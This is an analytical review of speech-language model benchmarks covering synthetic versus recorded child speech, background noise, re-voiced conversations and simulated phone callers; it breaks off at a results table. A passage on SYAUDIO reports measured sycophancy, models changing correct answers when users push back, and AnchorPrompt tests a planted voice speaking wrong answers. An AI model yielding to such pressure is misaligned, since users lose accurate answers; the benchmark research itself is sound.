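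The team had independent annotators review samples in random order to check that the recordings were still intelligible. The average human error rate was 4.7 percent, close to what the recognizers achieved on undistorted read English. This suggests that people can follow most of the speech that recognizers get wrong. But the team had already discarded unintelligible recordings, which lowers the human error rate. The average also covers the whole benchmark, so it does not show how well people understand clipped speech or young children.

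### Recorded and synthetic children

Children were by far the hardest group of English speakers for the seven recognizers to transcribe. Error rates were 18.2 to 29.4 percent on 300 recordings of children, compared with 2.2 to 6.8 percent on accented speech and 0.2 to 2.9 percent on speakers aged 50 or over.

Tay and colleagues used this group to compare recorded and synthetic speech. They used a TTS system, Qwen3-TTS, to generate the same transcripts in childlike voices. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7 percent on the synthetic speech and 21.7 percent on the recordings. The team found by listening that the synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children. A developer who relied on the synthetic test would have underestimated the error rate on the recordings by a factor of about six.

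In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with cloned voices. They used the TTS system OmniVoice to copy the voices of children in two collections, using a single clip of about four seconds for each child. In ENNI, children aged 7 to 12 tell stories from pictures, and in MyST, schoolchildren talk with a science tutor. A small version of Whisper had a WER of 19.8 percent on the ENNI recordings and 7.7 percent on the synthetic ENNI speech.

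After the team fine-tuned Whisper on synthetic ENNI speech, its error rate was 2.1 percent on new synthetic clips and 16.4 percent on the recordings. This relative gap is larger, but part of it comes from training and testing with the same synthesizer. Fine-tuning on recorded ENNI speech instead gave error rates of 4.4 percent on synthetic clips and 8.8 percent on recordings. The synthetic test therefore ranked the two versions in the wrong order, since the version trained on synthetic speech made almost twice as many errors on recordings of real children.

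Four years earlier, synthetic child speech had been harder to recognize than real child speech. Jain, Yiwere and colleagues (2022), in *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-tuning Results*, adapted an older TTS system, Tacotron, to children's voices and tested its speech with wav2vec2, a recognizer trained on adult audiobooks. Jain and Corcoran (2023), in *Improved Child Text-to-Speech Synthesis through Fastpitch-based Transfer Learning*, repeated the test with a newer system, FastPitch. The table compares these results with those from 2026 and omits the fine-tuned recognizers.

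| Study | TTS system | Recognizer | Synthetic speech, WER % | Recorded speech, WER % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2022 | Tacotron | wav2vec2 | 25.63 | 15.27 |
| Jain and Corcoran, 2023 | FastPitch | wav2vec2 | 17.61 | 15.27 |
| Tay and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | Whisper Large V3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026 (ENNI) | OmniVoice | Whisper-small | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026 (MyST) | OmniVoice | Whisper-small | 8.2 | 22.2 |

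Better synthesizers are probably the main reason for the reversal. The 2022 system often distorted or dropped the first or last word of a sentence and slurred others, so the synthesizer caused many of the recognizer's errors. Replacing it with FastPitch and keeping the same recognizer removed most of the gap. By 2026 the synthetic voices were clear, but the recordings were as difficult as before. The synthetic error rate in these studies therefore depends largely on how clear the TTS system's speech is, and is a poor measure of how hard children are to understand.

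The recognizers also changed, however, and none of the studies isolates the effect of the child's voice. Jain and colleagues compared 120 synthetic clips with 120 recorded ones, based on the same four children, but the synthetic voices spoke standard test sentences while the recorded children talked about science. In WildASR the texts matched, but the speakers, delivery and recording conditions could all differ. Goodarzi and colleagues matched the collections but not the individual test sentences. They also removed "um" and "uh" from the texts before synthesizing them, although these fillers can make children's speech harder to recognize.

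To help separate these causes, researchers could record the same children reading and talking freely, then synthesize both sets of words in clones of the children's voices. Other teams cannot yet do this with WildASR's recordings. According to the page for Boson AI's *WildASR* (2026), licensing restrictions limit the public release to seven sets of English recordings, none of them child speech.

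## Background noise in tests of speech-language models

WildASR leaves out the noise people most often talk over, such as rain, traffic and other conversations. It also measures only transcription, whereas a speech-language model has to answer. Several other benchmarks add everyday sounds to speech and score the answers. Their results differ on how much harm noise does, partly because they use different sounds at different volumes, and partly because losing a few words matters more in some tasks than in others.

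### Layered sounds and six tasks

For *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mixed environmental sounds into clean speech to imitate a classroom, a pasture, extreme weather and an outdoor scene. Each environment has four kinds of sound, and the team added between one and four clips at a time. They looped or cut each clip so that the noise lasts as long as the speech. Each recording has 17 versions, including the clean original.

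The volume of the added sounds is unclear. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that scales each sound to the same average power as the speech. One sound would produce a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, and four would produce about −6 dB. But they also state that they fixed the scaling factor at 1, which would leave every sound at its original volume. All the models received the same files, so their scores can be compared, but the scores can't be matched to a particular SNR.

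The table shows results for one of the eleven models, Step-Audio 2 mini, as more outdoor sounds are added. On clean speech, it had the median score for transcription, mathematics and questions about a passage. The mathematics problems and open-ended instructions were originally written text, so their audio is probably synthetic.

| Task | Speech | Clean | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
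|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER, lower is better) | recorded | 3.9 | 7.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 66.7 |
| Speaker's gender | recorded | 87.0 | 86.0 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| Speaker's emotion | recorded | 56.8 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Questions about a spoken passage | recorded | 81.4 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 61.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | probably synthetic | 58.2 | 51.6 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
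| Mathematics | probably synthetic | 75 | 47 | 26 | 12 | 6 |

With one added sound, the model still transcribed audiobooks with a word error rate under 8 percent, but its mathematics score fell by more than a third. The other models followed a similar pattern, with their median mathematics score falling from 75 to 43 while their median score on passage questions stayed at about 81.

The results of Zhang and colleagues fit poorly with their conclusion that noise damages reasoning far more than perception. With a single added sound, Step-Audio 2 lost 18 points on recognizing emotion, a perception task, but two on answering questions about a passage, which takes some reasoning.

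A likelier explanation is that some tasks depend more than others on hearing every word correctly. If a model mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" in an arithmetic problem, its answer will be wrong even if its reasoning is perfect. A passage usually offers several clues to the same fact. To find out whether noise also harms reasoning, a tester could have the model transcribe the noisy problems and then solve its own transcripts. The transcription scores in RSA-Bench can't answer this question because they come from audiobooks. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a set of only 100 problems and a margin of error of up to ten points, but the drop is much larger.

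The word error rates (WER) also need careful interpretation. Qwen3-Omni's WER rose from 1.7 percent on clean speech to 557 percent with four outdoor sounds, while it still scored 74 on passage questions. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family had a WER of 50 percent even on clean audiobooks. Zhang and colleagues found that under heavy noise some models commented on the audio instead of transcribing it, or repeated a single word endlessly. As in WildASR, such outputs inflate the WER, so it doesn't reliably measure how many words the model could make out.

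### Which sounds do most harm

The next table gives the median of the eleven models with three added sounds, calculated from their individual results.

| Environment | Sounds | WER | Mathematics | Passage questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 3.9 | 75 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Classroom | clock, coughing, typing, drinking | 18.4 | 47 | 82.3 | 65.8 |
| Pasture | cows, dogs, hens, sheep | 36.6 | 22 | 79.0 | 53.8 |
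| Extreme weather | rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes | 46.5 | 13 | 76.5 | 45.6 |
| Outdoors | playing children, birds, streams, footsteps | 61.6 | 6 | 73.5 | 30.2 |

The environments rank in the same order by their effect on performance in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance outdoors to the children, whose voices overlap with the speaker's in frequency. That is plausible, but they compared whole scenes rather than individual sounds. The outdoor scene also contains running water, a continuous noise much like the rain in the second-worst scene, whereas classroom sounds such as typing leave short gaps in which a model can recognize words. The outdoor clips may also have been louder if the sounds kept their original volume.

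*WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares background voices with other sounds more directly. The test has 1,000 synthetic questions in cloned voices of children, adults and older people, plus 100 questions recorded by two native English speakers. One noisy version plays three random audiobook clips behind the question, and another plays a sound such as a siren, a dog or a vacuum cleaner. Both lowered the quality of the models' answers, and the voices lowered it more. However, the description of the mixing gives the sources of the noise but not its level, so the voices may have done more harm partly because they were louder.

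Background voices mattered much less in *VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese test made entirely from recorded speech. The team compared each difficult recording with an ordinary recording of the same request, by the same speaker where possible. They made the fast speech by processing existing recordings. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 20 (worst) to 100 (best).

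| Condition | GLM-4-Voice, ordinary → changed | Median change, nine models | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 79.0 → 43.8 | −27.0 | −38.0 to −18.3 |
| Fast speech | 88.3 → 39.1 | −13.9 | −49.1 to 0 |
| Elderly speakers | 80.4 → 46.3 | −5.4 | −42.9 to −0.4 |
| Television in the background | 86.2 → 80.4 | −4.4 | −8.7 to −1.5 |
| Conversation in the background | 82.7 → 78.5 | −4.1 | −24.4 to +1.8 |
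| Outdoor noise | 93.1 → 94.9 | +0.6 | −4.6 to +3.4 |

Hu and colleagues write in VCB Bench that echo, fast speech and elderly speakers each lowered GLM-4-Voice's score from over 80 to below 40. In their detailed scores, only fast speech brought it below 40, though all three drops are severe. Echo is the only condition that badly hurt every model. This is surprising because reverberation hardly affected the typical recognizer on read English in WildASR. The echo in VCB Bench may have been stronger.

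GLM-4-Voice, GPT-4o Audio and MiMo-Audio each lost more than 40 points on fast speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost none. There are only 46 fast clips, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Background voices lowered scores more than outdoor noise did here, as in WildSpeech-Bench, but most models lost only a few points. Kimi-Audio, the exception, lost 24 points with background conversation. The two benchmarks differ in language, in models and probably in the volume of the voices, so neither gives a general figure for how much a nearby conversation lowers scores.

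### Why white noise is a different test from a competing voice

White noise is a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency. Testers often use it because it is easy to generate and reproduce, but its spectrum is a poor match for that of speech. In a file with 16,000 samples per second, only an eighth of the noise power lies below 1 kHz, where vowels have most of their power. At an overall SNR of 0 dB, vowels can therefore exceed the noise in that range by as much as 9 dB. The noise mainly masks faint, high-pitched consonants such as "s" and "f".

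Another voice overlaps with the speaker's much more, though some of the speaker's words can be heard during its pauses. Because the other voice also contains words, a model can recognize every sound correctly and still answer the wrong person, which cannot happen with white noise.

In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of white noise and added speech using the same questions about recordings of animals and people. Qwen3-Omni scored 73.0 percent on the clean recordings and 68.9 percent with white noise at 10 and 0 dB. When a synthetic voice spoke a wrong answer inside the recording, no louder than the recording, the score fell to 40.0 percent. The team designed that voice to mislead, and background conversation rarely contains a wrong answer to the user's question. Still, the results show that a model that performs well in white noise may not perform well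 when someone else is talking.

That limits what we can conclude from one of the most favorable noise results. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o Audio choose the better of two spoken answers, then repeated the test with white noise. The answers were synthetic, in 12 stock voices. At 1 dB, the model kept between 73 and 93 percent of its verdicts, depending on the verdict, and ties were the least stable. Without noise, swapping the order of the answers left about 90 percent of verdicts unchanged. The noise therefore changed the verdict somewhat more often than an irrelevant change of order did.

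Choosing between two long answers is also easy in noise, because the judge can miss many words and still tell which answer is better. It may even choose by length, which noise does not hide. Manakul and colleagues found that when people rated two answers as equal, the model tended to prefer the longer one. A verdict that stays the same when noise is added is therefore evidence of consistency, but only weak evidence that the model understood the speech.

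White noise lowered scores more in *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), where models answer multiple-choice questions about a spoken passage in 110 languages and dialects. The recorded part comes from 2M-BELEBELE, the spoken reading test that Meta built after rejecting synthetic speech. *PolySpeech-100* tested four open models with white noise at two levels. Noise at about 20 dB lowered their scores by at most six points, and the results for 0 to 5 dB are shown below. Guessing would score 25 percent.

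| Model | 10 major languages (recorded) | 19 Chinese dialects (synthetic) | 81 other languages (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9 → 75.9 | 78.6 → 70.5 | 40.2 → 33.0 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84.8 → 65.7 | 77.1 → 66.4 | 43.3 → 31.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 61.1 → 49.3 | 76.0 → 68.0 | 33.7 → 28.1 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 60.4 → 47.4 | 68.2 → 55.6 | 31.6 → 28.7 |

Noise removed a larger share of the above-chance accuracy of two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat, in the 81 less widely supported languages than in the major ones. Guessing would score 25 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni kept 85 percent of its margin above that score in the major languages and about half in the others, while Fun-Audio-Chat kept 68 percent and 33 percent. Measured in points, noise seems to have the smallest effect in the less widely supported languages for three of the four models, but their scores there were already close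 to chance and had little room to fall.

All four models lost more points in noise on the recorded major languages than on the synthetic dialects. Synthetic speech may hold up better in noise, perhaps because it starts out cleaner. The difference could equally come from the languages themselves, since the major languages were recorded and the dialects were synthetic. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between models' performance on their data and on human recordings. That supports using synthetic dialects to compare models, but it does not show that noise lowers scores by the same amount on both kinds of speech.

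### How people speak in noise

People in noisy places speak louder, at a higher pitch and with longer vowels, and they shift more of the voice's power into the higher frequencies. This largely involuntary change is called the Lombard effect, after the French doctor Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911. Listeners understand such speech in noise more easily than speech produced in quiet, even when both are played at the same volume.

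Adding street noise to a calm recording leaves out the changes people make to their speech in noise. The result is unrealistic, since people seldom speak softly beside a busy road. The test may be too hard, because a real speaker would have raised their voice and improved the signal-to-noise ratio, or too easy, because a model trained mainly on calm speech might perform poorly on a strained voice. Determining which error is larger for a given model requires recordings of people speaking in noise.

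RSA-Bench, WildSpeech-Bench, PolySpeech-100 and τ-Voice, which simulates customer-service calls, all add noise to finished speech, so the voice does not change in response to it. This problem is greater with synthetic speech, because a synthesizer does not adjust its delivery to noise added later. VCB Bench comes closest to the real situation, because its speakers recorded some requests again in noisy surroundings. If they could hear the noise, their voices probably changed. But the scores reflect both the noise and any change in voice, so they do not isolate the Lombard effect.

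*SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) also compared artificial mixtures with natural recordings, but to test whether models detect background sounds, such as a siren that a deaf user might want an assistant to mention. The researchers laid environmental sounds over recorded dialogue and asked five models to describe the audio. Most descriptions left the background out. In 75 percent of a sample of the errors, the model reported what the person said but not the sound behind it. Ignoring background sound would help a model in RSA-Bench but would prevent it from alerting a user to a siren.

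The models identified background sounds more easily in natural recordings than in mixtures. Iyer and colleagues suggest this is because real sounds come and go, whereas the sounds in a mixture play under all the speech. RSA-Bench loops its sounds so that they also play throughout, so it too may be harder than real surroundings.

Two other tasks were harder with natural recordings than with artificial audio. In one, models had to tell whether a sound was approaching or receding, which the team had imitated by raising or lowering the volume. In the other, models had to transcribe sentences that mix languages, which the team had produced with a synthesizer. Artificial audio can therefore make a test too hard or too easy, depending on the task.

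Iyer and colleagues also conclude that the overall ranking of the models stayed much the same, although the rankings on individual tasks changed. They had only 20 natural clips for each task, so each clip counts for five percentage points, and a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points. Twenty clips are enough to detect a large shift in difficulty but not to confirm a ranking of five models.

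### Cleaning the audio and preparing the model

Zhang and colleagues tried four programs that remove noise before the model receives the audio. In the classroom scene, Qwen2-Audio's results were mostly worse than with no cleaning. With one added sound, cleaning raised its WER from 4.2 percent to between 5.6 and 12.9 percent. With four sounds, the WER rose from 14.6 percent to between 30.6 and 55.7 percent. Its mathematics score with one sound fell from 62 to between 29 and 55. Some programs improved the scores for passage questions, open-ended instructions or emotion at certain noise levels, but always by less than three points.

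Noise removal also removes parts of the speech and adds distortions that may not have been in the models' training data. The team adds that older signal-processing methods do more harm than neural networks, but their results support this for only one of the two older programs. The other had a lower WER than both neural networks at every noise level. The classroom scene also had the least room for improvement, because its sounds had done little damage. These results are a reason not to clean audio by default, but they don't prove that cleaning never helps. Barański and colleagues greatly reduced Whisper's errors with a different operation, cutting out stretches without speech.

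AnchorPrompt adapts the model and leaves the audio unchanged. Mousavi and colleagues insert eight vectors (lists of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words) between the audio and the question, and train only these vectors. During training, the model answers a question from the clean recording and then from a distorted version, and the vectors are adjusted until the two answers agree. For silence and for noise a hundred times as strong as the recording, the training target is a refusal to answer.

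The largest gain on noisy audio was Qwen3-Omni's on MMAR, a set of reasoning questions about speech, music and other sounds. With white noise at 10 and 0 dB, its accuracy rose from 50.2 to 66.1 percent. Its accuracy on clean audio also rose, from 62.0 to 69.5 percent, so nearly half of the gain was not specific to noise. The accuracy lost to noise fell from 11.8 points to 3.4. On the same questions, the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from NVIDIA, hardly changed (53.8 to 53.9 percent). A written instruction to rely on the audible evidence did not help Qwen3-Omni, and it made Qwen2.5-Omni refuse so many questions that its accuracy fell.

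The method also helped against the misleading voice, raising Qwen3-Omni's score from 40.0 to 73.6 percent, but the training had included voices of that kind, as well as white noise. The method helped little against reverberation, which was not in the training. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, reverberation lowered accuracy by the same amount as before the training, to within a percentage point.

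## Audio MultiChallenge: human conversations re-voiced by a synthesizer

Most of the noise benchmarks give a model one question at a time. Audio MultiChallenge, which the data company Scale AI published in December 2025, tests whether speech-language models can follow conversations in which users change their minds, refer back to things they said minutes earlier and argue with the model's answers. Gosai and colleagues built it from recorded speech, then replaced the users' voices with a synthetic one to see whether the scores changed. Scores rose for every model that answered in text, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

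### The conversations and the grading

The benchmark has 452 unscripted English conversations from 47 speakers. Each has three to eight user turns, with about two minutes of user speech on average, and tests one of four skills:

- Inference memory (132 conversations) means using an earlier detail without a reminder, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert recipe. In 42 of these, the detail is only in the sound. Heavy rain behind the first turn, for example, should affect later advice on what to wear.
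- Instruction retention (120) means continuing to follow instructions, including conditional ones, such as changing the format of the answers after the user says a certain phrase.
- Self-coherence (83) means not abandoning a sound answer merely because the user questions it.
- Voice editing (117) means applying changes that the user makes in mid-sentence or in a later turn, like the shopper who wanted four yuccas and then six.

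These counts come from Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* page, because the paper's table swaps the last two.

The speakers talked to GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried to make the model fail. In about two-thirds of their attempts they worked from a "blueprint", a strategy that language models had found by probing the same two systems with synthetic speech. They put the blueprint into their own words and stopped once the model failed. The speech is spontaneous, but some of the changes of mind were probably deliberate. Pass rates are much lower than they would be in ordinary use because every conversation had already made a model fail.

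After each conversation, the speaker wrote a rubric, a list of about four yes-or-no requirements for the final answer. A model passes only if its answer meets all of them. The language model o4-mini grades the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.87). It grades the text of each answer even when the model also speaks it, so bad pronunciation doesn't lower the score.

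Every model receives the same history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's replies as text, and answers only the last turn. If each model gave its own replies throughout, the recorded user might soon respond to something the model never said. The drawback is that the user cannot react to the model being tested.

In the original results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 54.7 percent, although it met an average of 83 percent of the individual requirements. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 3.8 Flash first with 60.4 percent, followed by Salesforce's Launa Omni 1 with 59.7 and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.4. Each score has a margin of error above four points, so the true order of the three is unclear. Among models that answer aloud, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 48.5 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

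OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) puts that model "13.8% higher" than GPT-Realtime-1.5. The older model scored 34.7, so the figure is a difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 40 percent. Gosai and colleagues instead report the effect of synthetic speech in relative terms, which makes a small difference look large.

### The same conversations in a synthetic voice

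For the re-voicing experiment, Gosai and colleagues transcribed the user turns with Whisper Large V3 and converted the transcripts back to speech with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. They used 385 conversations, leaving out the 42 that depend on a sound and 25 with interruptions or side conversations.

The table gives the percentage of conversations each model passed. The change in conversations follows from the percentages.

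| Model | Output | Recorded | Synthetic | Change in conversations | Relative change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | text | 55.58 | 56.62 | +4 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 47.53 | 49.09 | +6 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | text | 41.56 | 42.86 | +5 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 25.97 | 27.79 | +7 | +7.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | text | 27.27 | 28.05 | +3 | +2.9 |
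| GPT-4o Mini Audio | text | 15.84 | 17.92 | +8 | +13.1 |
| GPT Realtime | text | 24.16 | 29.35 | +20 | +21.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | audio | 24.42 | 23.64 | −3 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio | audio | 14.03 | 13.77 | −1 | −1.9 |
| GPT Realtime | audio | 20.52 | 20.00 | −2 | −2.5 |

All seven models tested with text output scored higher on synthetic speech, by an average of 7.5 percent in relative terms. The three tested with audio output all scored lower, by an average of 2.5 percent.

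Relative changes make the gains of weak models look larger than they are. GPT-4o Mini Audio's relative gain of 13.1 percent represents only one more conversation than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 7.0 percent, because GPT-4o Mini Audio started from a lower score. Overall, the seven models passed 34 percent of the recorded conversations and 36 percent of the synthetic ones, a gain of two percentage points, or between seven and eight conversations per model. GPT Realtime accounts for 20 of the 53 extra passes, and without it the average gain is 1.4 points.

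The ranking changed slightly, with GPT Realtime rising from sixth of the seven to fourth, passing GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 12 conversations separated these three models on recorded speech, so their order there was not very informative.

### Whether the gain exceeds chance

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some conversations would change between pass and fail even if the audio stayed the same. A paired comparison uses only the conversations whose result changed, and tests whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

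Gemini 3 Pro Preview's gain of four fails that test. Even if four conversations changed to a pass and none changed to a fail, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. GPT Realtime's gain of 20 would be significant at the 5 percent level if no more than about 90 conversations changed in total, for example with 55 gained and 35 lost. But it is the largest of ten differences, so it is more likely than a typical one to be partly due to luck.

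The agreement among the seven models is better evidence than any single gain. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would move in the same direction only once in 64 tries. But the results are not independent, because four of the models come from Google and three from OpenAI, and all seven received the same synthetic clips. A few conversations that came out especially clear could have raised every score. A small real gain with text output is the most likely explanation, though the evidence is fairly weak. Running the original recordings a second time would show how much the scores change when the voices stay the same.

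The fall with audio output is six passes out of 1,155 answers, which could easily be chance, though Gosai and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the spoken mode for human input. With the synthetic voice, GPT Realtime passed 20 more conversations when it wrote its answers and two fewer when it spoke them, although the user audio was the same in both modes. If the synthetic voice had made the user much easier to understand, both modes should have benefited.

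The choice of conversations also favors synthetic speech. Each one entered the benchmark because a model failed on the recording. If a mumbled word caused the failure, that word is probably clear in the synthetic version. Conversations that would have confused the model only in a synthetic voice never entered the benchmark. Lau and colleagues' study of false alarms had the opposite bias. The bias here should be strongest for the two models the speakers were trying to make fail. Those models gained only three and six conversations with synthetic speech, so the bias is probably small.

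### What transcription removes

The experiment changed the wording and pacing as well as the voice. Whisper leaves out many hesitations and can get unclear words wrong, and the synthesizer then reads the transcript at an even pace. Gosai and colleagues describe the synthetic input as slower and more structured.

In the recording, the shopper may rush the last three words of "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." If Whisper transcribes this as "Let's make it four yuccas. No, six." the synthesizer will probably pause at the period and pronounce "six" clearly, which makes the correction easier to notice. Transcription can also make a conversation harder. If Whisper transcribes "six" as "sick", the model receives a clearly spoken wrong word instead of a blurred "six" that it might have worked out from context.

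If cleaner wording explains the gain, conversations full of self-corrections should benefit most. The next table shows the results by skill, with net changes summed across all seven models with text output and all three with audio output. The numbers of conversations are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Skill | Conversations | Text output, % | Net change | Audio output, % | Net change |
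|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice editing | 103 | 30.2 → 33.7 | +25 | 14.9 → 12.9 | −6 |
| Instruction retention | 117 | 37.1 → 39.0 | +15 | 20.8 → 18.5 | −8 |
| Self-coherence | 79 | 34.2 → 35.6 | +8 | 24.5 → 26.6 | +5 |
| Inference memory | 86 | 34.1 → 34.9 | +5 | 19.4 → 20.5 | +3 |

With text output, voice editing makes up about a quarter of the conversations but nearly half of the net gain. Inference memory, which mostly depends on facts the user stated plainly, hardly changed. This is the expected pattern if the cleanup helps. But voice editing got worse with audio output, and the text gain averages fewer than four conversations per model, so the pattern supports the explanation without establishing it.

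Gosai and colleagues also gave language models Whisper's transcripts as text, as in a cascade. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 214 of the 385 conversations from the recordings, 218 from the synthetic speech and only 192 from the written transcripts. The model must have handled written turns less well than spoken ones, perhaps because, as Gosai and colleagues suggest, newer Gemini models had more training on audio. Information lost in transcription doesn't explain the lower score, since the synthetic speech was also made from Whisper's transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking did best on text, with 160 passes from recordings, 165 from synthetic speech and 176 from text.

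A tester could separate the effect of the voice from that of the words by having people read Whisper's transcripts aloud and comparing those readings with the synthetic versions. Since the words would be the same, any difference would come from the voice, its delivery and the channel. Synthesizing word-for-word transcripts that keep every "um" would be cheaper, but generated disfluencies lack the slowing and slurring around real ones.

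Recorded speech matters most in the 67 omitted conversations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 33 of them from the recordings but only 23 from transcripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29 and 22. A synthetic version made from the transcript would also have lost cues such as the sound of rain or the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-5 passed 24 of the 67 with only the text, so some can be solved from the words alone.

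Models also did poorly on sound cues when they had the recordings. Across all models, the share of rubric requirements they met was 36.5 percent lower, in relative terms, for the 42 sound-cue conversations than for the rest of inference memory. They failed even when the clips were short, so Gosai and colleagues concluded that the models often miss the sound rather than forget it later.

Replacing spontaneous speech with a synthetic reading of its transcript probably made the test slightly easier for models that answered in text. Scale Labs draws a broader conclusion from the re-voicing, that "clean training audio masks real-world failure modes," but the experiment cannot support this because it changed only the test audio, not the training audio.

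### Arithmetic questions read aloud

A second comparison, published in January 2026, used the same synthesizer and found no advantage for its speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) presents SYAUDIO, which tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the evidence contradicts them. It has 4,319 questions about audio, including 1,319 arithmetic word problems and 1,000 moral scenarios voiced by gpt-4o-mini-tts.

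To check whether the synthetic voice affected the results, three people each recorded 100 of the arithmetic problems. They read the same text that the synthesizer had spoken. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Model | Synthetic | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini Audio | 95 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 95.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 47 | 49 | 51 | 47 | 49.00 |

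Yao and colleagues then had the user push back against correct answers. GPT-4o Mini Audio changed 2.1 percent of them with the synthetic voice and an average of 1.0 percent with the human readers. Qwen2-Audio changed about 70 percent in both cases, but its figures need some caution because the 73.14 percent given for the second reader is not a whole number of the 51 answers the model first got right.

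GPT-4o Mini Audio was tested in both experiments. Synthetic speech raised its score by two points in conversation and lowered it by less than one point in arithmetic. These results do not conflict, because a two-point difference is only two of the 100 arithmetic problems, and Qwen2-Audio's scores for the three readers differed by up to four points. The arithmetic experiment makes a loss as large as the 2017 end-to-end model's 21 points unlikely for these readers and problems, but it could not have detected an effect as small as the one in Audio MultiChallenge.

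Reading aloud also removes many possible causes of a gap, such as self-corrections and carelessly pronounced numbers. Each problem is short and has four answer choices, so a model that mishears a number may get a result that is not among them and try again. In an Audio MultiChallenge conversation, the user may make several changes over two minutes, and a model that misses one of them fails. Yao and colleagues describe their check as limited and call for more speakers, accents, microphones and recording environments.

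The check has a more basic problem. Yao and colleagues instruct the model to use only the audio, but their prompt template also has a field for the written question. In their worked arithmetic example, that field contains the whole problem. If the models also received that text in the comparison of voices, GPT-4o Mini Audio could have scored 95 percent without using the audio.

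## τ-Voice: customer-service agents and simulated callers

Audio MultiChallenge uses recorded user turns, so the user cannot react to the model under test. On a real call, if the agent gets a name wrong, the caller repeats it, spells it or hangs up. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates the caller with a language model that chooses the words and a TTS system that speaks them.

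τ-Voice, a paper from Princeton and the customer-service AI company Sierra, tested three voice agents. The agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with realistic audio. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text, so realistic audio accounts for only part of the gap between voice and text.

### The tasks and the caller

The 278 tasks come from an older text benchmark, τ²-bench. Of these, 114 are about retail orders, 50 about flights and 114 about phone service. The agent has a policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. After the call, software compares the database with the correct final state, and there is no partial credit.

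GPT-4.1 plays the caller. Its instructions include the reason for the call, what the customer knows and what they have forgotten. They also tell it to be brief, say "um" now and then, and give details only when the agent asks. The conversation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, and each side sends and receives sound in every step, so both can talk at once. While the agent is speaking, GPT-4.1 decides every two seconds whether to interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". It gets the agent's words as text, so it never mishears them.

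In the realistic condition, the caller's words go through these steps:

1. The TTS system ElevenLabs v3 speaks them in one of five voices, each designed from a written description of a person with a particular accent, age and mood.
2. The simulator adds a background recording, such as a busy street or a television, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB.
3. About once a minute, it adds a burst such as a car horn or a barking dog, at −5 to +10 dB. The loudest bursts have three times the power of the voice.
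4. It inserts coughs, sneezes and remarks meant for someone else, such as "hold on".
5. It muffles a fifth of the utterances, as if the caller had turned away from the phone.
6. It compresses the result with G.711, the landline codec that WildASR also tests.
7. It deletes pieces of 150 milliseconds to imitate lost data packets. The losses come in clusters, as on a real network, and average about 2 percent.

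The clean condition uses two American voices and leaves out noise, muffling, packet loss and interruptions. Ray and colleagues call its audio "studio-quality", but it still goes through the telephone codec. No condition omits the codec, so its share of the gap between text and clean speech is unknown. Most recognizers in WildASR performed well with G.711 on read English sentences. Spelled surnames are harder to recognize, because "S" and "F" sound alike over the phone and there is no surrounding sentence to help distinguish them.

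### Results

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on one attempt. The voice columns show results for clean audio, then for realistic audio. The agents were Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 and xAI's Grok voice agent, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Domain | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
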